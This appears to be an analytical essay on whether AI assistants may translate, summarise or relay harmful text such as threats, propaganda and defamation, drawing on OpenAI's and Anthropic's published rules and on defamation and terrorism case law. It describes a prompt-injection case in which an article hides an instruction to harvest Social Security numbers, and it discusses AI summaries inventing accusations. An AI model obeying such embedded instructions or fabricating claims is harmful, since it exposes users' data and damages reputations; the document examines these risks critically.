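Extremist propaganda harms people by winning over some of its readers, and naming its author may not put those readers off. An admired author's name can even add to its appeal. Critical framing is more useful than naming the author, but only if readers take it in along with the propaganda.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a model must not write a pamphlet recruiting young people to the Islamic State, even with a disclaimer. In another, a model may quote a line of antisemitic propaganda from the 1930s for a user who wants to understand why such language is harmful, provided it identifies the line as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. These are the company's judgements, and it offers no data on how readers react. They make practical sense, though, because anyone can delete the disclaimer and hand out the pamphlet, while a single line inside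 an explanation of why it is dehumanising has little value to a recruiter.

The effect of criticism also depends on who reads it. A history class and a young man who has been thinking about joining an armed group may read the same criticism, but only the class is likely to trust it. Imitation raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a resident who wants to frighten a family out of the building can use the neighbour's letter as a template, whatever the assistant writes above it.

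Harmful instructions remain usable when an assistant quotes or criticizes them. Chu and colleagues call the risk from spreading true but dangerous information an information hazard, and people also use the term for the information itself, such as directions for making a weapon. A reader can follow a quoted page on opening the tenant's lock whether or not the assistant approves of it. Criticism can make the instructions more dangerous if it points out a step that would have failed. Private facts also remain usable when quoted, since anyone who reads the tenant's telephone number can dial it.

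### The argument from small added harm

Attributing harmful text to its author leaves much of the harm in place, so a model that relays the text needs some other justification. The most common one is that the model's contribution makes little difference. OpenAI bases its rule that models may transform text users supply on this argument.

1. The user already has the text.
2. Translating, summarising or reformatting it adds little to the harm the user could do with it.
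3. Other tools could do the same job.
4. Many people have legitimate reasons to ask.
5. So the model should comply.

The first three premises imply that complying does little harm, and the fourth that it does a lot of good. A simple inequality shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from people who mean harm, *B* the benefit to each honest user, and *H* the harm that each malicious user can add with the model's help. On average, complying does more good than harm if

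(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

*B* and *H* measure only the difference the model makes compared with what the user could have done without it. If one request in a hundred is malicious, the model should comply as long as *H* is less than 99 times *B*. Translating a hateful letter probably passes this test. Translating working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people might fail it even if only one request in a million were malicious.

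The tenant's letter shows what is wrong with the first two premises. She has the letter but cannot read it, so she does not know that it contains a threat until someone translates it. Translation adds the most when the reader could not have understood the original, so it is far more valuable than a spelling check, both to her and to someone who has found a weapon manual in a language he does not know. For translation, *B* and *H* therefore tend to rise together, and the second premise fails in the cases where people need a translation most.

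Other transformations vary in how much they add to a text's potential for misuse. Changing the file format of a text that the user can already read adds almost nothing. Classifying it adds even less, since the output may be the single word "threat". A summary can add a good deal if it extracts two usable pages from a rambling three-hundred-page manuscript.

If the neighbour asks for the translation, the first premise is fully true, since he can read his own letter, but the second fails, because the threat has its full force only once the tenant understands it. The language of the request is a clue to who is asking, because the tenant will normally write in her own language and the neighbour in his. This is far from conclusive, since a friend who speaks the neighbour's language might be requesting the translation for the tenant.

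The third premise is largely true. OpenAI points out that many tools without advanced AI can translate, format and check spelling. Harmful text is also easy to obtain. Chu and colleagues got their test texts from a small "uncensored" model trained to comply with every request. But a moderation filter may flag such a text as harmful even if its instructions would not work. Other tools may also handle handwriting, rare languages or long technical documents poorly, and these are the jobs for which people most want a capable assistant.

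If another tool would have served the malicious user equally well, it would have served the tenant too, and a refusal would delay her by only a few minutes. The availability of other tools therefore reduces both *B* and *H*, which lowers the stakes of the decision without favouring compliance or refusal. The premise also depends on what other companies do. If every provider complied because the others would, each could truthfully say that it had made no difference, even if together they had made a dangerous manual readable in every major language.

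A different objection is that responsibility does not depend only on making a difference. A getaway driver is still responsible if the robbers had a second driver ready. Chu and colleagues compare the model to a conscientious translator, who would stop work on harmful material, and the comparison is appealing partly for this reason. But it assumes that the translator is helping with something wrong, and translating a threat so that the tenant can report it is not wrong. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on who is asking and why.

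The fourth premise concerns who makes these requests. OpenAI mentions content moderators and annotators, who label text for research or for training software. Police officers, lawyers, historians and victims could be added. OpenAI gives no figures, and the share of honest requests surely varies with the text and the task. Most people who want a threatening letter translated into their own language have probably received it, while most who want one polished have probably written it. Few people have a legitimate use for a translation of weapon instructions that work, and a moderator usually needs only a classification or a short description.

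### Text the assistant finds, repairs or sends to others

The argument assumes that the user already has the text, so it does not automatically extend to text that the assistant fetched. If the tenant gives the assistant a link to the neighbour's post, the difference is slight, because she could open the page herself. The difference is larger if the landlord asks what people are saying about her, because the assistant then searches, selects the accusation and shows it to someone who might never have seen it. With dangerous instructions, finding and selecting the right pages may be most of the work, and an assistant that combines several harmless-looking pages can produce something that was on none of them. The availability of search engines and the number of honest users still favour complying, but the assistant can no longer rely on the user already having the text.

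An assistant can also cause harm by filling gaps in damaged text. Suppose damp has blurred the verb in the neighbour's threat, leaving "I will … you". An assistant that fills the gap with "kill" may give the police a death threat that he never made. It should mark the word as illegible and, if a guess would help, offer one that is labelled as a guess.

A model's guess at a detail in dangerous instructions may be harmless if wrong but disastrous if correct. A copy with a missing quantity may be useless until a model adds the figure from what it learned in training, which gives the user information that his text did not contain. The boundary between transforming and repairing a text is not perfectly sharp, since every translator has to choose between possible meanings of an ambiguous word. But replacing a figure the author got wrong is clearly more than translation, however obvious the mistake.

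The argument is weaker when the text reaches a new audience, even if the assistant copies it exactly. The tenant already has the letter, but if she asks for a version to post in a group chat for two hundred residents, they will meet the accusation for the first time. The experiments on repetition suggest that some of them will find it a little more believable when they next hear it. Newsrooms have long debated this kind of amplification. Translating for the public can also have legal consequences. Tarek Mehanna, an American, was convicted of supporting al-Qaeda, and his translations for a website formed part of the case. The tenant may have good reasons to warn the other residents, but she could do so without repeating the slurs or the accusation, by posting a notice that someone in the building has received threats and that the police have the letter.

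The argument from small added harm thus supports reproducing a source for the person who supplied it, but not adding to it, correcting it or spreading it. An assistant that translates the letter for the tenant reproduces it. The assistant adds to the letter if it guesses the blurred verb without saying so, and corrects it if it tidies the neighbour's grammar so that his threat reads more clearly. It spreads the letter if it posts it to the group chat or translates it for the neighbour to deliver. Some of these actions may still be justified, but the justification has to come from the particular case, because the fact that the user already has the text no longer provides one.

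A faithful translation of a working weapon manual lets its reader build the weapon, even if the model adds nothing, corrects nothing and has only one reader. For information hazards of this kind, the severity of the possible harm has to count separately from how much the model contributed.

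## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and each uses its document in training. Both documents would let a model translate the neighbour's letter for the tenant, but for different reasons. OpenAI has a specific exception for text the user supplies. Anthropic has no such exception and asks Claude to weigh the harm a reply might do against the good.

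### OpenAI's transformation exception

OpenAI's exception covers transformation tasks, which are requests to translate, summarise, classify, reformat or correct text the user has supplied. It was very broad at first. The *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, told the assistant never to refuse to transform or analyse user-supplied content. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of May 2024, lists "Don't provide information hazards" among the draft's rules, but the exception took precedence over that rule. Read literally, the exception required the assistant to translate instructions for any weapon if a user pasted them in and asked for a translation.

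OpenAI narrowed the exception in February 2025 by sorting disallowed material into three categories, which the commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* summarises.

| Category | Main contents | May a model write it from scratch? | May a model transform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Information hazards and sensitive personal data | No, even for teaching or historical research | Yes, if the user supplied it |
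| Sensitive | Erotica and gore, for example | In suitable contexts, such as medicine, history or news | Yes, if the user supplied it |

The rule against hateful content is under the same heading as the rules on erotica and gore, so the exception should also cover slurs in a pasted letter.

By October 2025 OpenAI had spelled out the limits of this exception. A model should accept only "limited requests" to work on text the user has supplied directly, and its reply may contain only material drawn from that text. It may not guess at missing parts of disallowed text, or clarify or correct instructions for doing something harmful. It may not use a link, a title or a reference to fetch disallowed material. The exception applies only to information, so a model may not carry out a prohibited action even if the user describes it as a translation of a written plan.

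Most of these limits follow from OpenAI's reason for the exception, which is that the model's help adds little harm. A model that fills a gap or fetches a page gives the user something new. The limit on corrections is harder to apply because OpenAI also permits improving a text's grammar. Restoring a missing "not" is ordinary proofreading in most documents, but in instructions for making an explosive, it could make them work.

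OpenAI's two examples are mild. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the model should translate the question. In the other, a user attaches an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should assume that the user has the right to share the file and produce the spreadsheet. This example shows that an attached file counts as directly provided, and that a model may reformat personal details about people who aren't part of the conversation. A model often has too little context to recognise misuse, so OpenAI leaves that largely to other measures, such as monitoring accounts for unusual activity.

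Neither example involves a threat, a slur or a dangerous instruction, so they give little help with the hardest case, a pasted manual for a weapon that could kill thousands. As worded, the exception permits a translation that adds nothing. But OpenAI also says its models should never be used to help create biological or nuclear weapons. The word "limited" leaves room for a refusal, and models are supposed to default to inaction when two top-ranked rules conflict. OpenAI therefore probably wants a refusal here, but the rule should say so explicitly, because it begins by telling models to comply.

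OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. The latest version, introduced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the guidance around five values, including minimising harm and being honest. The release note (also in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*) lists new guidance on memory, personalisation and human oversight but does not mention transformation tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The exception for transformation tasks has probably survived in much the same form, though even a small edit could have changed one of its limits. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. The same is true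 of the cannabis question and the alumni directory.

### The propaganda quotation and the pamphlet

The transformation exception does not apply when the user supplies no text and the model has to find or write the harmful words itself. Two of OpenAI's examples of this involve extremist material.

In one example, OpenAI approves a reply that quotes a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains, as the user had asked, why such language is harmful. It rejects a reply that quotes the same line but says only that it dates from the 1930s and was a common slogan.

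Both replies attribute the line to someone else, so neither presents it as the model's own view. OpenAI rejects one of them because it lacks context and critical framing. So when a model picks the harmful words itself, OpenAI expects more than attribution. When the user supplies the words, OpenAI asks for no criticism, and a model could translate the whole leaflet without adding a comment if the user pasted it in. OpenAI does not explain this difference, but there is a good reason for it. A model that chooses a quotation decides what the reader will see, while a person who pastes in a leaflet has already decided to read it and usually knows what it is.

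The rejected reply has a second fault, which makes the example less informative. The user also asked why the language is harmful, and the reply doesn't explain that. The example therefore doesn't show whether a bare, dated quotation would be acceptable for a museum curator who wants one line for a display about the 1930s and will write the commentary herself. OpenAI's general rule allows hateful material in critical, analytical or educational contexts, and the museum would arguably provide one.

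In the other example, the Islamic State recruitment pamphlet, OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model describes the group's mass killings, says it does not endorse the group's views, and then supplies the pamphlet. Such a disclaimer can be accurate without addressing the problem, which is that the model wrote new propaganda. In Goffman's terms, the model has declined to be the principal, the person whose position the words express, but it is still the author. In the 1930s leaflet example, the model only repeated one line of propaganda that someone else had written.

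The approved reply declines to write the pamphlet and instead outlines how such pamphlets work, how to tell when someone is being drawn in, and how families and teachers can respond. OpenAI adopted this style in September 2025 under the name "safe completion". The model helps with whatever part of a request it safely can.

In a third example, a user says he wants to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosives. OpenAI wants the model to refuse because "helping would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". A disclaimer doesn't make helping acceptable here either, as OpenAI also rejects a reply that declines to help with a bomb and then calculates the volume of "a sphere". The model should do the same school geometry for someone who has expressed no such plan.

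A model should refuse to calculate a volume for someone who has said he means harm because it would knowingly be helping him. That is a better reason than "endorsement", which is the wrong word here because the calculation doesn't present any attitude as the model's own, and nobody reading it would think the model approved of bombs. Knowingly helping is equally a reason to refuse to relay content, since a model can translate a threat without endorsing any of it and still help the person who wants to deliver it.

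### Commands inside documents

Both companies also tell their models to treat instructions inside the text they are working on as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes OpenAI's rule from the first draft of the Model Spec, dated May 2024.

OpenAI now ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which a user can override implicitly. Quoted text, attached files and tool results come last, with no authority of their own. When a user pastes text without quotation marks, the model should work out where the pasted text begins and ends and treat it as quoted.

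In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, tell the user about the request, and ask whether the user wrote it or copied it from the web page by accident, because only the user can authorise it. The model doesn't need to ask about the neighbour's order to tell nobody, because he obviously meant it for the tenant. It can translate the order with the rest of the letter.

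OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 update that tool results sometimes contain instructions the user wants followed. A model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask before following any that could have serious side effects. It should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the user's own project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

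Anthropic's rule is nearly identical, and also covers instructions from other AI agents that are not among the parties Claude works for. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take into account that the email contains them. In the tenant's case, the order to keep quiet is evidence of intimidation, and Claude could point this out to her.

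### How Anthropic weighs harm

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies to its general-access models, but not fully to some specialised ones. Its honesty rules don't settle whether Claude should translate a threat for the person who wrote it, so Claude has to judge the potential harm. The factors the constitution lists include how likely the harm is given the plausible reasons for the request, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available.

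Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. Others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the potential harm is so small. This calculation is similar to the one behind the argument from small added harm, but it applies whether or not the user supplied the text.

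Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for output that nobody requested than for output that someone did, and it treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that occurs through another person's free choice.

When the tenant asks for a translation of the letter, she is requesting the slurs too. If she asked only for the letter's date, Claude would need a good reason to include the slurs. A warning that the letter threatens violence would also be unrequested, but its value to her would easily justify it. A landlord who asks what people are saying about the tenant is making a vaguer request. He has asked for gossip in general, but Claude would be choosing which accusation to show him.

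If Claude translates the neighbour's threat into English at his request and he puts it under the tenant's door, Claude has facilitated a harm that he chose to inflict. If Claude posts the letter in the residents' group chat, it spreads the accusation directly, even if the tenant told it to.

Live interpreting is harder to classify. Suppose Claude is interpreting between the tenant and the neighbour on the stairs, and he threatens her. He chose to make the threat, but she understands it only when Claude translates it. Anthropic's distinctions suggest that Claude is less responsible than the neighbour, but not how much less. They also don't account for what matters most to the tenant, which is knowing that he has threatened her.

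Claude may also decline part of a task, but Anthropic wants it to do so openly rather than present a watered-down version as complete. OpenAI similarly requires a model to tell the user what type of information it removed and why when local law forces it to leave something out. Under either rule, a model that blanks out the slurs has to tell the tenant it has done so.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's approach is easier to predict for relayed text. A company that builds a translation service can read the exception and know roughly what the model will accept. Anthropic's approach handles unforeseen cases better, but careful readers could disagree about what Claude should do in a given case. But Anthropic also has a few fixed prohibitions. Claude must never help anyone trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties,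 and must never generate sexual material involving children, whatever the context. Anthropic's rules are therefore clearer than OpenAI's about translating a pasted weapon manual, at least when Claude can tell what the translation is for.

### The tenant's letter under both sets of rules

Neither company discusses a case quite like the tenant's. The table shows what their rules most plausibly imply.

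| Request | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant pastes in the letter and asks for a translation | Translate all of it | Translate all of it |
| She asks for a summary for her landlord | Summarise it, adding no accusations | Summarise it, and make clear that the accusation is the neighbour's |
| The neighbour pastes in the letter and gives no reason | Translate it | Probably translate it, since the tenant could have sent the same message |
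| The neighbour says he wants to scare her into leaving | Refuse | Refuse |
| Someone asks for a more frightening version | Refuse | Refuse |
| The tenant wants a reply in the same voice | Decline the slurs and threats, and offer a firm reply | The same |

The neighbour's two requests get different answers because he states his purpose in only one of them. When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the task, OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions and comply. It also forbids them from asking about intent to decide whether to refuse. As a result, the tenant doesn't have to prove that she is a victim before she can read her own mail, but a neighbour who doesn't reveal his purpose also gets a translation.

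A request for a more frightening version makes the user's purpose clear even if they don't explain it. The request resembles improving grammar, which is permitted, but that exception lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI's separate rule against helping with illicit behaviour still applies, and it covers improvements to a user's own plans.

OpenAI's rules don't let the model write the reply the tenant wants, because the slurs and threats in it would be new. But users can override OpenAI's rule against abuse, so the model can help her call him a coward and a bully, provided it leaves out his race and doesn't threaten him.

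The exception allows a model to summarise supplied text but does not require it to attribute the claims, and the summary for the landlord shows why this is a weakness. A requirement to attribute them has to come from elsewhere in the Model Spec. OpenAI lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the errors a model might make, and warns that social media could amplify it. Anthropic's rule against creating false impressions covers the missing attribution more directly.

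After translating the letter, a model may also need to respond to the danger it describes. OpenAI wants models to try to prevent imminent physical harm without taking over. In one of its examples, a user reports that someone is loitering outside her home at night and won't leave. The model should tell her how to contact the emergency services, and it violates the rules if it says it is calling the police itself. Likewise, the model should give the tenant her translation, suggest that she show it to the police, and leave the decision to her.

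OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, including by whistleblowing, which conflicts with Chu and colleagues' view that a model should stop and report harmful material. The company itself monitors conversations automatically, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if someone faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This seems better for threatening letters, because a model that sees only the text can easily mistake the victim for the author, and a human reviewer who can see more of the conversation has a better chance of telling them apart.

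### Text that a tool brings back

The table assumes that someone pasted in or attached the letter. If the tenant links to the neighbour's post instead, OpenAI's exception doesn't apply, because it covers only content that the user includes directly.

How much this matters depends on what the post contains. OpenAI permits hateful language in critical, analytical or educational contexts, so a model could still report the slurs from a fetched page if it explained what they were. Restricted material has no such exception. If the neighbour has published the tenant's phone number, a model may repeat it when the tenant pastes in the post, but arguably not when the model opens the page itself, because OpenAI tells models to refuse requests for private information even if it is available online.

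Stricter treatment of fetched text makes sense because the user may not have had it before. But the rule gives odd results when assistants read users' own mailboxes, shared folders and messages, as people increasingly let them do. Suppose the neighbour emails his threat and the tenant asks her assistant to summarise the day's messages. OpenAI's reason for the exception is that the user already has access to the text, and she does, since the email is hers and she could paste it in. But the email reaches the model as a tool result, so on a strict reading the exception doesn't apply because she hasn't provided the text directly.

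Under the rule on commands, a model should not obey the neighbour's email, but the rule does not cover how much of the email the model may repeat. The label on a message does not settle this either, because applications can put the same text into a conversation in different ways. One moderation service might insert a reported post into the user's message, while another has the model fetch the post with a tool. Only the first case clearly falls under the exception, although the post and the moderator's purpose are the same in both.

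A better test would be whether the user already has access to the particular text and has asked the model to work on it. An email in the tenant's own inbox would pass, as would a post she can open with one click, but the results of an open-ended search would not. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude can reach these answers without a new rule because it is already supposed to consider how much its help adds, but developers can't be sure it will reach them every time.

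*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents of this kind, and that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. Text from tools would be a sensible subject for shared guidance, because one company's model may fetch the neighbour's post and another's may summarise it for the landlord, and each might leave it to the other to make clear whose accusation it is.

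## Who answers in law for repeated words

If the landlord refuses to renew the tenant's lease after reading that she steals parcels, the tenant may want to sue. The neighbour made the accusation, a residents' website carried it, and an AI assistant included it in the summary the landlord read. Courts worked out rules for such chains long before chatbots existed, mostly in defamation law. A defamatory statement damages someone's reputation, and that person can normally sue only if the statement reached at least one other person. Libel is defamation in writing or another lasting form.

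### Publishers, distributors and conduits

English and American judges traditionally sorted people who passed on a statement into three groups, according to how much control each person had over its content.

| Position | Typical example | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A newspaper that prints a reader's letter | Much as the letter's author would be, because its editors chose to print it |
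| Distributor | A bookshop or library | Only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the item was defamatory |
| Mere conduit | A telephone company | Hardly ever |

Under the older common law, a publisher was liable for a false and damaging statement no matter how carefully it had checked. The US Supreme Court relaxed this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which required public officials to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court later extended this requirement to other public figures. Private people usually have to prove at least negligence.

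A conduit has much stronger protection. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a man used rented telephone equipment to play callers a recording that accused a bishop of fathering illegitimate children. New York's highest court held that the telephone company had not published the recording, even if it knew what the recording said.

In two early internet cases, a service's liability for other people's words depended on whether the court treated it as a distributor or a publisher. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor of a newsletter that an outside firm uploaded to it. CompuServe won because it had not read the newsletter. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive posts, which left it worse off than if it had not screened them.

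The same assistant can resemble all three. When it types out the tenant's scanned letter, it acts much like a telephone line. When it searches the web for the landlord and picks an accusation to show the tenant, it acts more like an editor. It is harder to say who knows what the relayed words contain. A bookseller learns what a book contains by reading it or a complaint about it, whereas a model processes every word it relays while nobody at the company reads any of them.

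### Repeating a libel is a libel

Someone who repeats a defamatory statement to a new audience is normally liable as if they had made it first. Lawyers call this republication. Naming the source or quoting it accurately is no defence. If a newspaper prints "the neighbour says she steals parcels" and the accusation is false, the sentence can be libellous even though the neighbour did say it. To plead truth, the newspaper would have to prove that she steals parcels, not just that the neighbour said so.

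According to Marsili, a person who quotes the neighbour asserts only that he said it, but the courts are concerned with the damage to the tenant. Without the rule, anyone could also spread a rumour without being liable by putting "people say" in front of it.

The rule does not cover every use of the letter. A translation that only the tenant reads does not libel her, because no third person has seen it. If she asks for a summary and gives it to the landlord herself, her consent may defeat a claim, although asking for a summary hardly amounts to consenting to a sentence that calls her a thief. The landlord's own web search is the clearest case of republication, because the assistant shows the accusation to a new reader without the tenant's involvement.

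Courts allow some repetition because the public needs it. Under the American fair report privilege, a newspaper may give a fair and accurate account of an official proceeding or document, such as a trial, even if the account repeats a false accusation made there. The privilege depends heavily on attribution. In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a magazine partly blamed air traffic controllers for a plane crash, as an official inquiry had arguably done, but did not mention the inquiry. A federal appeals court refused the magazine the privilege because readers could not tell that the article was reporting on an official document, though the magazine won on another ground.

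A broader and more contested exception comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). An editor at the society, which protects birds, had written that scientists who used its bird counts to defend the pesticide DDT were being paid to lie. The *New York Times* reported the charge, named five scientists and included denials. A jury awarded damages to three of them, but a federal appeals court overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects accurate and disinterested reporting of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts the charges. The court denied this protection to a publisher who "espouses or concurs in" the charges, or who distorts them to launch their own attack.

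This narrow exception, known as neutral reportage, depends on the difference between relaying and endorsing. The US Supreme Court has never adopted it, and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in 2004. English law now has a statutory version for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute to which the claimant was a party. The landlord's assistant could not rely on *Edwards*, because the neighbour is not a prominent organisation and the tenant is not a public figure.

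### Endorsement before the European Court of Human Rights

European states have their own laws on hate speech and defamation, but the European Court of Human Rights can find that a punishment under those laws violated freedom of expression. In several of its leading cases, the judges asked whether a journalist had adopted someone else's words.

Jens Olaf Jersild, a Danish television journalist, interviewed three members of a racist youth group called the Greenjackets in 1985. He cut several hours of conversation to a few minutes, which included abuse of immigrants and Black people. Danish courts convicted the young men of making racist statements and Jersild of aiding them. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held, by twelve votes to seven, that his conviction violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The majority considered the broadcast as a whole.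 Its introduction placed the interview in a public debate about racism, and Jersild challenged some of the remarks, for instance by mentioning Black people with important jobs. The majority concluded that the broadcast could not objectively have appeared intended to spread racist views. It added that the Convention did not protect the Greenjackets' own remarks.

The majority in *Jersild* accepted framing that was mostly implicit, but some of the dissenting judges thought Jersild had done too little to condemn what he broadcast. In *Thoma v. Luxembourg* (2001), the court added that states may not generally require journalists to distance themselves formally from every quotation that might insult somebody. OpenAI's rule for the propaganda leaflet lies somewhere between the positions of the majority and those dissenters in *Jersild*.

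*Magyar Jeti v. Hungary* (2018) concerned a link. Football supporters had stopped their bus outside a school attended mainly by Roma children and shouted racist abuse. A Hungarian news site reported this and linked to a YouTube interview in which a local Roma leader blamed the political party Jobbik. Hungarian courts held the site liable for spreading the false claim through the link, whether or not it had acted in good faith. The Strasbourg court found a violation and listed the questions that national judges should ask:

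1. Did the journalist endorse the content?
2. Did the journalist repeat it without endorsing it?
3. Did the journalist merely link to it, without endorsing or repeating it?
4. Did the journalist know, or should the journalist reasonably have known, that it was defamatory or otherwise unlawful?
5. Did the journalist act in good faith, with the care expected of responsible journalism?

The site had neither repeated nor approved the claim about Jobbik. An assistant that answers from the web usually repeats a page's content and adds the link as support, so its answer would raise the second question, about repetition, and often the first, about endorsement. The later questions concern knowledge and professional care, so even someone who relays a claim without endorsing it may have to answer for carelessness.

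### The Mehanna translations

In criminal law, translating a text can matter regardless of the translator's opinion of it. Tarek Mehanna, an American pharmacist, travelled to Yemen in 2004, where prosecutors said he hoped to find a terrorist training camp. He found none. Back in Massachusetts, he translated Arabic material for a website sympathetic to al-Qaeda, including a text listing 39 ways to take part in jihad. In 2011 a federal jury convicted him on four terrorism charges and three charges related to lying to investigators, and a judge sentenced him to seventeen and a half years in prison.

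Prosecutors gave the jury two grounds for convicting Mehanna on the main terrorism charges, his trip to Yemen and his translations. They argued that the translations were a service to al-Qaeda and therefore "material support". Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the trial judge told the jury that independent advocacy was not a crime, and that work counted as support only if Mehanna had done it in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction.

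The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2013. It approved the jury instructions and held that the evidence about Yemen was enough by itself to support the four terrorism convictions. It therefore did not decide whether the evidence about the translations would have been enough. The jury had returned a general verdict, so nobody can tell whether it relied on the translations. No court held that an American can go to prison for translating propaganda, although the case is often cited as proof of that.

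The courts did accept a test based on whom a translator works for. Mehanna plainly sympathised with much of what he translated, but under the judge's instructions the jury could not convict him for sympathy without coordination. A translator who despised al-Qaeda but worked to its orders for pay would have been more likely to be convicted. A historian who translates the same text for a seminar provides no service to the group, even if the two translations match word for word.

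### Why protection for intermediaries fits generated text badly

The Prodigy decision alarmed members of the US Congress because it gave online services a reason not to remove offensive posts. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no provider or user of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Federal crimes and copyright are among the exceptions.

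Courts have read Section 230 broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts joking about the attack and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL as he received threatening calls. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his suit even though AOL had been told about the posts. The ruling removed the traditional liability of distributors as well as that of publishers. Section 230 also protects users, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) California's highest court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. An American who shares a libel unchanged on social media is therefore usually not liable in a civil suit.

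This protection applies only if someone else provided the information. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, a federal appeals court interpreted this to include a site that contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost protection for questions that made users state preferences about the sex and family status of flatmates, but kept it for a blank box in which users wrote whatever they liked.

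A model composes its answers, so it seems to be at least a partial creator of all of them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who drafted Section 230, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. But the Roommates test leaves room for argument. If an assistant faithfully translates a defamatory post, it chooses the English words, but everything defamatory in them came from the person who wrote the post. If it invents an accusation, the company's system supplied the unlawful part. On this reading, Section 230 might protect the company when its assistant relays content accurately, but not when it fabricates. Whether a summary is protected would depend on what the assistant kept and what it added.

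The European Union's Digital Services Act offers narrower protection, which depends on the kind of service. A mere conduit is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. A hosting service, which stores material that users supply, is not liable as long as it does not know of illegal content and acts quickly once it learns of any. Neither has a general duty to monitor, but a court can order either to stop an infringement.

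A translation modifies all of the information, so an assistant that translates is not a mere conduit. It is not clearly a host either, because the tenant supplies the neighbour's letter but the assistant produces the English version. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, if a German court regards an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the content itself. Google argued in Munich against treating output as the provider's own statement.

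### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

In Germany, someone whose rights a publication violates can ask a court to order the person responsible to stop. Judges distinguish between direct and indirect interferers. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a direct interferer is responsible for its own statements, while an indirect one, such as an ordinary search engine, becomes liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it adopts other people's content as its own. The Federal Court of Justice's test for adoption is whether a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the operator had taken responsibility for the content. The court also tells judges to be cautious about finding adoption.

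On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied this test to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries had brought the case. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". On two days in January 2026 this search produced overviews that began "Yes". One stated that the business was known for dubious practices, and the other that there were indications of scams. They then listed features of the supposed fraud, such as subscription traps and changing company names, and advised readers what to do.

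Both overviews linked the publishers to businesses they had no connection to. The sources included a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, but it did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they used its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on 10 February produced a similar overview.

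Google argued that it had asserted nothing, because its search engine automatically displayed information from third parties and did not adopt that information in an overview. It said readers could see the links and would therefore understand that the text was based on other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they should not trust AI-generated information blindly. Google also pointed to customers' complaints on review sites and maintained that the publishers had not shown it any obvious violation.

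The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the search with a "Yes", grouped the alleged practices under headings and recommended action, none of which a list of links does.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection with the other firms. The court gave this reason the most weight.
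- Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms.
- Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on, without contacting anybody. It could not reasonably do the same for every page on the web.
- People can find their way around the internet with ordinary links. The Federal Court had spared search engines a duty to check pages partly because the internet would be unusable without them, and overviews are not indispensable in that way.
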